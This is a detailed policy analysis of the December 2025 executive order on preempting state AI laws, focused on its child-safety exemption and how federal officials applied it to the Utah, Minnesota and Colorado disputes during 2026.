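# The December 2025 Executive Order on State AI Laws and Its Child-Safety Exemption

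## What the order directs and how it came about

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) that the White House considers too burdensome with a single, light federal standard. The order set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court, put some of the states' federal grants at risk, and called for a federal bill to override state AI laws. Under the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the proposal to Congress "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety. This exemption appears only in Section 8, which covers legislation, and the sections on lawsuits and grants have no such limit.

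### Why a president cannot override state law alone

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which requires a state law to give way if it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes two ordinary ways this happens. Congress can pass a statute that displaces state law, expressly or by implication, or a court can decide in a particular case that a state law conflicts with valid federal law. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only where Congress has given it that power.

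An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work under him, and it does not bind the states. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, notes that this one does not purport to preempt any state law. It also gives the Justice Department no new ground for suing, because a suit against a state must rest on a federal statute or a provision of the Constitution, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote in a post quoted by LAist the week of the signing that an order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", although Congress in theory could. The White House therefore had to work indirectly, through courts, agencies, federal money and a request to Congress.

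### Two failures in Congress

Congress had already rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and budget bill, in mid-2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), his first version would have barred states that regulated AI from receiving money from a $42 billion broadband fund. A revised version limited the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

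Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium, and on 29 June she announced a compromise with Cruz. It cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, among others, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued from the punctuation that this condition applied to everything on the list. If so, the exemption would probably not have protected the laws it named. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, protects recording artists and falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it burdens AI disproportionately almost by design. Even under a more lenient reading, companies could have sued to test whether the laws were exempt.

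The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* reproduces a statement in which more than 130 organisations made a similar complaint, that states would now have to prove their child-safety laws imposed no such burden. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, told reporters that the amendment "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" (IAPP). Blackburn gave up the deal within two days. She said in a statement to Axios (2025) that until Congress passed measures such as the Kids Online Safety Act, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens." The Senate then rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (National Law Review).

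Supporters tried again to pass preemption, this time in the annual defence bill, but lawmakers again left it out. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) presents the order as the administration's response to that second refusal.

A draft of the order leaked in November. Bullock found the signed version almost identical in substance, though milder in tone. The draft criticised California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols, and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. The signed text drops both passages and criticises only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, lists the exemptions in Section 8 among the main additions. The draft did not mention child safety, which surprised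 Bullock because Republican preemption proposals had usually included some concession on it. After what happened to the June compromise, the omission would have been hard to defend in Congress.

### Sections 3 to 8

Sections 1 and 2 give the order's reasons and policy, and Section 9 contains general legal provisions. Sections 3 through 8 contain the directives. Most of these sections require officials to consult the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a White House post that the venture capitalist David Sacks held at the time.

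| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Role of the Special Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Consulted |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Consulted |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Issue a notice denying certain broadband funds to states with those laws | 11 March 2026 | None |
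| 5(b) | All departments and agencies | Decide whether other grants can carry conditions on AI laws | None | Consulted |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Section 4 list | Consulted |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on deception and AI models | 11 March 2026 | Consulted |
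| 8 | Special Advisor and the president's science adviser | Write a legislative recommendation | None | Joint author |

Under Section 3, the task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy of AI dominance through minimal regulation. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The preemption argument has little basis while there are so few federal rules on AI. Bullock adds that companies could bring such cases themselves, and that he knew of none against the best-known state laws.

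That leaves interstate commerce as the main theory. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have inferred from this a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even when Congress has not acted. In September 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that some state AI laws violate it because they heavily burden national commerce for safety benefits that are unlikely to appear. Supporters of this argument rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that even a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits.

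The main weakness is that the state AI laws generally treat local and out-of-state companies alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law does not generally violate the clause unless it purposely discriminates against outsiders to favor local business. In Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025), Jed Stiglitz of Cornell University said he found it difficult to see discrimination as the purpose of laws about public safety or bias. *Pike* is also an awkward precedent, because it concerned a rule requiring growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, and the Court specified that it was not dealing with safety legislation.

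The Harvard Law Review essay adds that companies can now vary a product by state. In the early years of the web, a federal court struck down a New York law on online content partly because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. The change seems to me a better defense of state rules on how a chatbot treats its users than of state rules on how a developer trains a model, since developers would not want to train a separate model for each state.

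Bullock does not rule out a win for the task force against a badly drafted law, such as one that burdened out-of-state developers and spared in-state ones. But when the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law in April 2026, its press release instead invoked the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the complaint does not mention effects on other states.

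Section 4 largely lets the Commerce Department choose which state laws to target. At a minimum, its evaluation must identify laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The resulting list has no legal force, but the broadband penalty depends on it, and the FCC's 90-day period starts only when Commerce publishes it. Commerce missed its 11 March deadline for the list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the agencies had not completed or announced the list or the other two items due that day, the broadband notice and the FTC statement.

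**Section 5** deals with broadband funding, and Bullock thinks it is the part of the order most likely to change what states do. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. The order threatens only the program's "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, which Bullock puts at more than $21 billion.

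It is unclear whether the government may withhold even this much. Congress wrote a formula for sharing out the money and did not authorise officials to hold it back over unrelated policies. The order tries to link the money to AI policy by requiring the notice to describe how differing state AI laws threaten broadband, an argument Bullock finds hard to take seriously. States can also cite a November 2025 ruling in which a federal court in Rhode Island threw out conditions tying transport grants to cooperation on immigration enforcement. But the BEAD statute exempts funding decisions from the usual law on arbitrary agency action, and in suits under the statute itself a court can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state might win and still wait years for its money, which would be harder for rural conservative states than for California or New York.

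The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in charge, has moved slowly. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported in March that the agency had postponed its guidance on how states could spend the $21 billion and which states might be ineligible. In September the agency invited applications for unused BEAD money to reach places that earlier rounds had missed, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that states were still waiting at the end of that month to learn how they could use all of their funds.

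Section 5(b) is vaguer and could affect more money. Agencies must consider whether to reserve discretionary grants for states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant runs. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants. Agencies probably cannot lawfully attach such a condition to most of those grant programs, but that depends on the statute behind each one.

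**Section 6** asks the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The likely targets are transparency laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But the FCC's governing statute covers telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption who studied this route and concluded that the FCC was highly unlikely to succeed.

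**Section 7** relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Its theory is that a law against algorithmic discrimination may force a model to give false answers, which deceive consumers, so federal law overrides the state law. When Trump signed the order, Colorado's law prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful, and none of its requirements appeared to force a model to give false answers. Bullock could find no case in which the FTC had used the ban to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, though a company could cite it in court.

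Section 8 calls for the legislative recommendation, which the White House released on 20 March 2026. The recommendation could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), state governments' purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined". These limits bind the people drafting the proposal, but Congress can ignore them. Section 9 provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a state could not win a case simply by citing the exemption.

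### David Sacks's role

The order gave Sacks no power to sue a state, put a law on the Commerce list or withhold a grant. The officials with those powers had to consult him, and he and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, jointly wrote the proposal to Congress. The signed version added the requirement to consult him on discretionary grants, and Bullock suggests this might make agencies slightly more willing to withhold money.

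Sacks's investments made his influence controversial. He served as a special government employee, a temporary status that allowed him to keep outside interests under ethics waivers. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still held more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers "sham ethics waivers" that let him profit from his position. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of holdings at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. His lawyer accused the New York Times, which had investigated the holdings, of a "willful misunderstanding" of Sacks's job, according to TheWrap's *David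 Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. The waivers are relevant to whether he broke the law, but they don't settle whether someone with those holdings should have helped choose which state laws to attack.

Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026, six days after the recommendations came out. Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks had reached the limit for special government employees, 130 working days in twelve months. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory committee, and said he would keep helping to advance the framework. The order assigns its consultation duties to the post he left. In September Trump said he would appoint an AI czar. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, read this as an attempt to counter the industry's bad publicity.

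### The administration's case and the federalism objection

At the signing, Trump argued that developers need one place to go for approval because no company could obtain it from 50 states. Sacks said that state legislatures had more than 1,000 AI bills before them and had passed over 100. Hendrix calls the first figure disputed. The Brennan Center, which opposes the order, had counted more than 149 important state AI laws in at least 40 states. According to the order, a patchwork of state laws is hardest on start-ups, and Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, called such a patchwork "a startup killer". Trump also argues that the contest with China for AI superiority makes state-by-state rules too risky, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

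OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for the measure on similar grounds and stood to gain from it. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, shared the complaint about cost. He signed his state's AI law and later backed broad federal preemption as a way to get rid of it.

Opponents object mainly to who is making the decision. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that states usually respond first to a new technology, then courts test particular laws, and Congress sets a national rule if the country needs one. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that the president was reviving a policy Congress had rejected twice. Conservatives had doubts as well. In *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, Jipping and Malcolm of the Heritage Foundation wanted a national AI policy that respected federalism "rather than further impairing it". DeSantis said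 that Florida was legislating within its rights under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government, and would win if the Justice Department sued. California had the most to lose. It had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

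Someone could accept all the administration's claims about costs and China and still think the remedy is a statute, which the order itself calls for. The order's case for acting sooner is that the most onerous state laws will do damage while Congress deliberates. The strength of that case depends on the legal tools available in the meantime, and most of them are weak. The threat alone did not stop states from pursuing AI laws. The Associated Press reported that by June 2026 legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, with Republicans among the sponsors.

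## What the child-safety exemption does and does not protect

Section 8 keeps state AI laws on "child safety protections" out of the preemption proposal to Congress, as long as those laws are "otherwise lawful". The Federal Register text defines neither phrase.

### The wording of Section 8(b)(i)

"Shall not propose preempting" restrains only the two White House advisers who write the recommendation, and only from asking Congress to override certain laws.

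The exemption covers only child-safety laws that are "otherwise lawful." If a state law violates the First Amendment or conflicts with a federal statute, the advisers may recommend overriding it even if it only protects children. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, warns that the First Amendment might still invalidate some of these laws. Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post, might do the same.

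The exemption covers only "otherwise lawful" state laws, which would weaken it even if it applied to lawsuits. Section 3 lets the task force challenge laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". An Attorney General who thought a chatbot law was unconstitutional could therefore sue over it without contradicting the exemption.

The words "relating to" make the child-safety exemption in Section 8 broad. FOSI's *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* (2026) warns about similar wording in federal bills, where a clause preempting any state law that "relates to" a subject could displace far more than the laws that conflict with federal rules. In Section 8, the breadth helps the states because the wording describes the laws they keep. Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, suspects that the drafters chose broad wording on purpose, to cover chatbots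 and other online risks to children as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). But when a law protects children in one provision and regulates something else in another, the order does not settle whether the exemption covers the whole law or only the provision about children. The two hardest cases of 2026, in Utah and Minnesota, both involved such mixed measures.

The order's other directives have no such exemption. The task force, the Commerce Department and the agencies that award grants must assess state laws against the policy in Section 2, which does not mention children. A federal disclosure standard under Section 6 could preempt a state law requiring developers to report on risks to children. Pfefferkorn points out that Section 7's language against altering "truthful outputs" would technically cover a ban on chatbots giving minors accurate information about suicide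 methods.

Section 1, which sets out the order's purpose, calls for a national framework that ensures "children are protected", but that framework would be a future federal law. The next paragraph, on what the administration will do in the meantime, mentions only curbing the most onerous state laws.

### What Sacks promised

Sacks's public statements went further than the order's text. In a post on X on 8 December 2025, three days before the signing, he defended Trump's plan for a single national rulebook. According to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025), he denied that it was an "AI amnesty" and called it "a question of jurisdiction". He also answered critics on what he called the four Cs: child safety, communities, creators and censorship. On child safety, he wrote that preemption would not apply to "generally applicable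 state laws".

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media project, took the post to mean that states could still regulate for child safety. But the post covered only generally applicable laws, which bind everyone whatever technology they use, such as a ban on possessing CSAM. It did not protect laws written for companion chatbots, because those are AI-specific. Section 8(b)(i) is broader on this point because it covers "State AI laws".

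At the signing, Sacks said the order gave the administration tools to push back on the most excessive state rules. He then added, as Hendrix recorded, "kids safety, we're going to protect, we're not pushing back on that." The order's text contains no such assurance about enforcement. The White House also said later, according to the Associated Press, that it would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud or to protect consumers and children.

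### Would officials apply it to lawsuits and grants?

Child-safety groups quickly noticed that the order's text did not match the promise. PACT, an anti-trafficking charity, quoted Sacks's remark in *Trump’s AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States* and replied that nothing in the order "creates a child-safety exception to the litigation threat". The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) reached the same conclusion in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI*. It warned that a state could face a lawsuit and lose hundreds of millions of dollars over a child-safety law if officials judged the law too burdensome. NCOSE also noted that the Commerce Secretary had to consult the White House's AI advisers but no advocates for children, and it urged supporters to write to the department. The group had feared that the order would penalise every state AI law, and was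 somewhat relieved that it did not.

In the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess*, Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, wrote that Sacks seemed to be deliberately misinforming governors, especially Republicans, about the exemption. He named New York's SAFE for Kids Act and Nebraska's Kids Code as laws that Sacks could choose to threaten. Mock wrote this after private conversations with governors' offices, so the charge of deliberate deception is hard to check. He also overstates Sacks's power when he leaves the choice of targets to Sacks's "whims", because the Attorney General and the Commerce Secretary had the final say. His reading of Section 8 is correct, though, and lawyers who were not campaigning on the issue agreed with it. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner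 & Block, Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) called the purpose section's language on children ambiguous and found "no explicit promise" that officials would leave such laws alone.

Pfefferkorn, who strongly dislikes the order, offers the best reply. She accepts that Section 8(b) formally limits only the proposal to Congress, but she predicted that officials, who can choose their targets, would treat the list of exemptions as a guide to the whole order.

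Pfefferkorn had several reasons to expect the federal government not to challenge state bans on AI-generated CSAM. The bans mostly punish the people who make and share it, so they place little burden on AI developers and fit the order's policy. Trump had also signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which outlaws sexual deepfakes of adults and minors made without consent. Suing a state over a child-protection law would be very damaging politically, particularly while the public was preoccupied with the Epstein files. The government also had too few staff to challenge every state AI law. Dozens of states had laws on AI-generated CSAM, while few had broad AI laws like Colorado's and California's, so leaving child-safety laws alone would free officials to pursue the laws they cared about most. Pfefferkorn expected the same restraint to cover new laws on chatbots and children, and she read the exemption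 as permission for states to pass them.

This is a forecast about how officials would behave, and a year of conduct is now available to compare with it.

### The task force and the agencies in 2026

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the order's language on AI dominance and the patchwork of state laws, and most of the order's grounds for suing. It leaves out the order's line about protecting children and makes no exception for child-safety laws. Bondi may have told her staff informally to avoid those laws, but she could easily have included that instruction in the memo, which went to every employee of the department.

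(In November 2026 the department set up a second AI task force, which coordinates its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes it, and it has a different job.)

The Commerce Department's list might have settled the question by naming child-safety laws or leaving them out. In June, three months after the deadline, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that the department had published neither the list nor the broadband notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also omits the list from its late-November account of the year's main federal attempts at preemption, naming only the order, the March recommendations and a proposed FTC statement. Without the list, no AI law has triggered the broadband penalty, so the fact that child-safety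 laws haven't is poor evidence that officials were applying the exemption.

The FTC voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comment on its proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal singled out.

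That law also drew the first federal intervention in a case against state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Colorado's statute required those who develop or use AI systems for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring to guard against discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups defined by race or sex, and because it excused discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs.

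The department did not say whether the task force was behind the case. Jenner & Block noted that the department's press statement did not mention the task force, although the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported that the complaint cited the order's policy. On 14 May Governor Polis signed a replacement law centred on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration got much of what it wanted, but no court ruled on its argument, so the case set no precedent. The case fits Pfefferkorn's forecast, since the department's first target was a broad discrimination law unrelated to children.

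### Utah's HB 286

The White House had already intervened against a bill with child-safety duties, Utah's HB 286. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google executive, sponsored it in early 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026) required developers of the most advanced models to write, follow and publish plans for public safety and child protection. It also required them to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and it protected employees who reported safety concerns. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, the bill capped penalties at $1 million and passed its committee unanimously.

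On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and calling it "unfixable". Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reported that the memo went to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate. White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times in the previous two weeks and urged him to drop the bill. A source told Axios that the officials offered no changes that would have made it acceptable. The bill then failed, and PYMNTS concluded that the memo had achieved its purpose.

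None of this breached Section 8(b)(i), because HB 286 was a bill, not a law, and the memo asked for its defeat in Utah rather than for preemption by Congress. The memo is much harder to reconcile with Sacks's assurance that the administration was not pushing back on child safety. *The White House is wrong* (2026), an opinion piece from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said that the assurance had proved misleading. The version in the Deseret News (2026) observed that the first state to face serious pressure was reliably Republican Utah, although the White House had justified the order by pointing to "woke" rules in Democratic states. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quoted its president, Brad Carson, as saying that the memo showed Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way".

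The administration could plausibly have argued, but did not, that including a child-protection plan did not make HB 286 a child-safety measure. The bill was mainly a transparency law for frontier developers, much like California's SB 53, which Sacks had criticised. This argument has some support, because Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, reported that other bills on chatbots and deepfakes were advancing in the same legislature that month. But if the child-protection duties were acceptable, the White House could have asked Fiefia to keep them and cut the rest, rather than calling the bill unfixable.

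### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In Minnesota the federal government came closer to opposing a child-safety law in court. The state enacted HF 1606 in May 2026, with 197 legislators in favour and one against. The law forbids companies that control a website, app or other software from letting users create realistic AI images that add intimate body parts to a photo of a real person. A violation can cost up to $500,000. The law protects adults as well as children, but the state tied it closely to child abuse. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

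xAI sued on 27 July and argued that the law violated the First Amendment. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without joining a case. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* describes the filing. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law and said that Washington shared Minnesota's aim of fighting sexual abuse imagery. Its complaint was that the law went further than the federal statutes. Federal law punishes only people who act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern and, for adults, applies only when the person has not consented. Minnesota's law had none of these limits, and the department argued that it could even cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

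These objections all concern how the law treats adults or companies that did not know what their users were doing. None is an argument for letting anyone make sexual images of children. But the filing also warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security", and Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the filing invoked the December order. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward signed the filing, and Bondi's January memo makes the associate attorney general the task force's vice chair. His signature suggests that people close to the task force did not regard this law as off limits, though it does not prove that the task force wrote the filing.

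The case also shows a limit of Pfefferkorn's argument, which assumed that child-protection laws would rarely cost AI companies money. She expected bans on AI-generated CSAM to be safe because they punish users rather than the companies that supply the tools, though she noted that laws against nudification services were beginning to appear. Minnesota's law costs an AI company money because it makes the supplier liable.

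On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI had waited too long to sue. He did not discuss whether the company was likely to win its First Amendment claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is therefore still undecided whether the law is "otherwise lawful", and nobody outside the court can tell whether the federal filing made any difference.

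By early December 2026, the Justice Department had not itself sued a state over a child-safety law, and no agency had announced a funding penalty for one. Pfefferkorn's forecast has held on both points, but it was less accurate about pressure short of a lawsuit. Such pressure killed a bill in Utah.

### How the states responded

State officials had begun to resist before Trump signed the order. Klapper and colleagues note that governors and attorneys general of both parties, including prominent Republicans, had opposed federal preemption on child safety. On 10 December 2025, the day before the signing, 42 attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies to demand better safeguards and testing for chatbots. The letter, which Mock describes, cited teenage suicides and other deaths allegedly connected to AI companions. Mock also lists powers that states could use whatever happened to their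 AI laws. For example, families can sue under ordinary product liability law when a chatbot harms a child, and a governor can refuse state contracts to companies whose chatbots endanger minors.

The Utah memo set off the sharpest Republican reaction. A week after it arrived, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, told a meeting of governors that states must have a role in regulating AI, including on child safety, according to Model Republic. On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reported that they cited the order's carve-out language in their letter. This may be the most practical use of the exemption so far, because it let the legislators hold a president of their own party to the order he had signed.

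State legislatures kept working on AI bills. The Associated Press found that by June a growing number of Republican-led and Democratic-led states were restricting how chatbots deal with children. Lawmakers had also moved from broad bills on bias to narrower ones, partly because governors had vetoed or resisted the broad ones as too hard on the industry. In Illinois, a bill requiring independent audits of the largest AI developers passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, the Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed Illinois, along with California and New York, as one of three states with laws on the most advanced models. On 1 December, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announced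 a technology trade association's finding that state regulation was still growing, with interest from both parties.

In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). One of them, Keith Ellison, was defending Minnesota's law against xAI at the time.

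## Which state child-safety laws the White House proposal would keep

On 20 March 2026 the White House released the proposal to Congress that Section 8 had called for, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is four pages long, including the cover, and contains a little over 30 recommendations but no draft bill.

### "Child safety" becomes "generally applicable"

The order barred Sacks and Kratsios from proposing to preempt lawful "State AI laws" relating to "child safety protections". In the recommendations, the White House asks Congress not to stop states from enforcing "their own generally applicable laws protecting children", which, unlike the laws the order exempts, may not be about AI. It gives the example of a ban on CSAM, which states could enforce even when AI had produced the material.

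*White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) explains that in some legal contexts, "general applicability" describes a law that covers a field without deliberately targeting it. A law on companion chatbots binds only the companies that offer them, so Congress could override it and still follow the recommendation. Child-safety experts told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that any state law mentioning data, AI or algorithms might not count as generally applicable.

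The proposal can be read more generously, as letting states keep laws written specifically to protect children. Its last part, on preemption, lists the police power, a state's general authority to protect health and safety, among the powers states should keep. States could still use it to apply "laws of general applicability" to AI developers and users, "including particular laws to protect children". A "particular" law sounds like one written for a specific problem. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists child-safety laws and laws of general applicability as separate items. Another point in favor of this reading is that Sacks and Kratsios would have obeyed Section 8(b)(i).

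The grammar supports the narrow reading, because "including" makes the children's laws examples of generally applicable laws. Sacks had also used the phrase "generally applicable state laws" in his December post on the four Cs, so the wording was probably deliberate. The narrow reading seems more likely, although Kraus notes that it fits poorly with the order.

The White House wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", a phrase it does not define. Even on the narrow reading, the proposal would preempt an AI-specific law outside the protected category, such as a chatbot law, only if the law imposed such burdens or crossed one of three limits on what states may regulate.

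### Requests to Congress on children

The White House wants parents to have tools to manage their children's privacy settings, screen time, exposure to content and accounts. It also wants AI services that minors are likely to use to have age assurance, a way to establish how old a user is. It says the method should be "commercially reasonable" and protect privacy, and gives the example of parental attestation, in which a parent vouches for the child's age. These AI services would also need features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The White House wants Congress to confirm that existing child privacy law covers AI, including its limits on collecting data to train models. Kraus takes this to mean the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which applies to children under 13.

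These requests leave many details to Congress, since the White House did not name the safety features it wanted or define a minor. Kratsios told The Daily Signal that age assurance could start in app stores, so that parents could approve the apps their children use, and that account controls might be more important. Advocates doubted that controls would achieve much. The Daily Signal cited internal Meta research, which found that parental supervision had little effect on children's use of social media, and a document in which TikTok admitted that families do not use the controls.

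The White House also advised Congress against "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability" that could produce excessive litigation. Kratsios argued that specific standards would give parents clarity. Carson (2026), in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, interpreted the advice as opposing the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms take reasonable measures against harms such as sexual exploitation and addictive design. Kraus called the advice itself fairly ambiguous, since opponents could use it against many different child-safety proposals. The advice concerns standards that Congress sets, but three days after its release an industry group was quoting it against a state bill in Tennessee.

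### Three limits on states

Under the recommendations, states should not regulate AI development, "unduly burden" people's use of AI for activity that would be lawful without it, or penalise AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

The White House justifies the ban on state regulation of AI development by calling such development "inherently interstate", with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Kraus takes "development" to mean creating a model, as distinct from deploying or using it. Under that reading, the ban would be more likely to block the requirement in California's SB 53 that large developers publish and follow a safety framework than its requirement to report safety incidents.

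The limit on burdening lawful uses is harder to apply. Kraus's example is Colorado's AI Act as it then stood, under which a business that used AI in hiring had to carry out annual impact assessments, while one that made the same decisions without AI only had to obey ordinary discrimination law. Reacting to a New York bill on chatbots that practise licensed professions such as law, Kratsios suggested that the principle would also reach state laws "banning particular verticals", or whole lines of business. But it is already illegal for a person to practise law without a licence, so the written limit does not obviously protect a chatbot that does so.

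On third parties, Kraus points to the duty Colorado placed on developers to protect consumers from discrimination when other businesses used their systems as intended. The law firm Proskauer described the third-party limit as "something like a liability shield".

The White House did not explain what should happen when one of its proposed limits on state laws conflicts with the powers that states keep. For instance, a generally applicable child-protection law might punish a company for helping someone else commit a crime.

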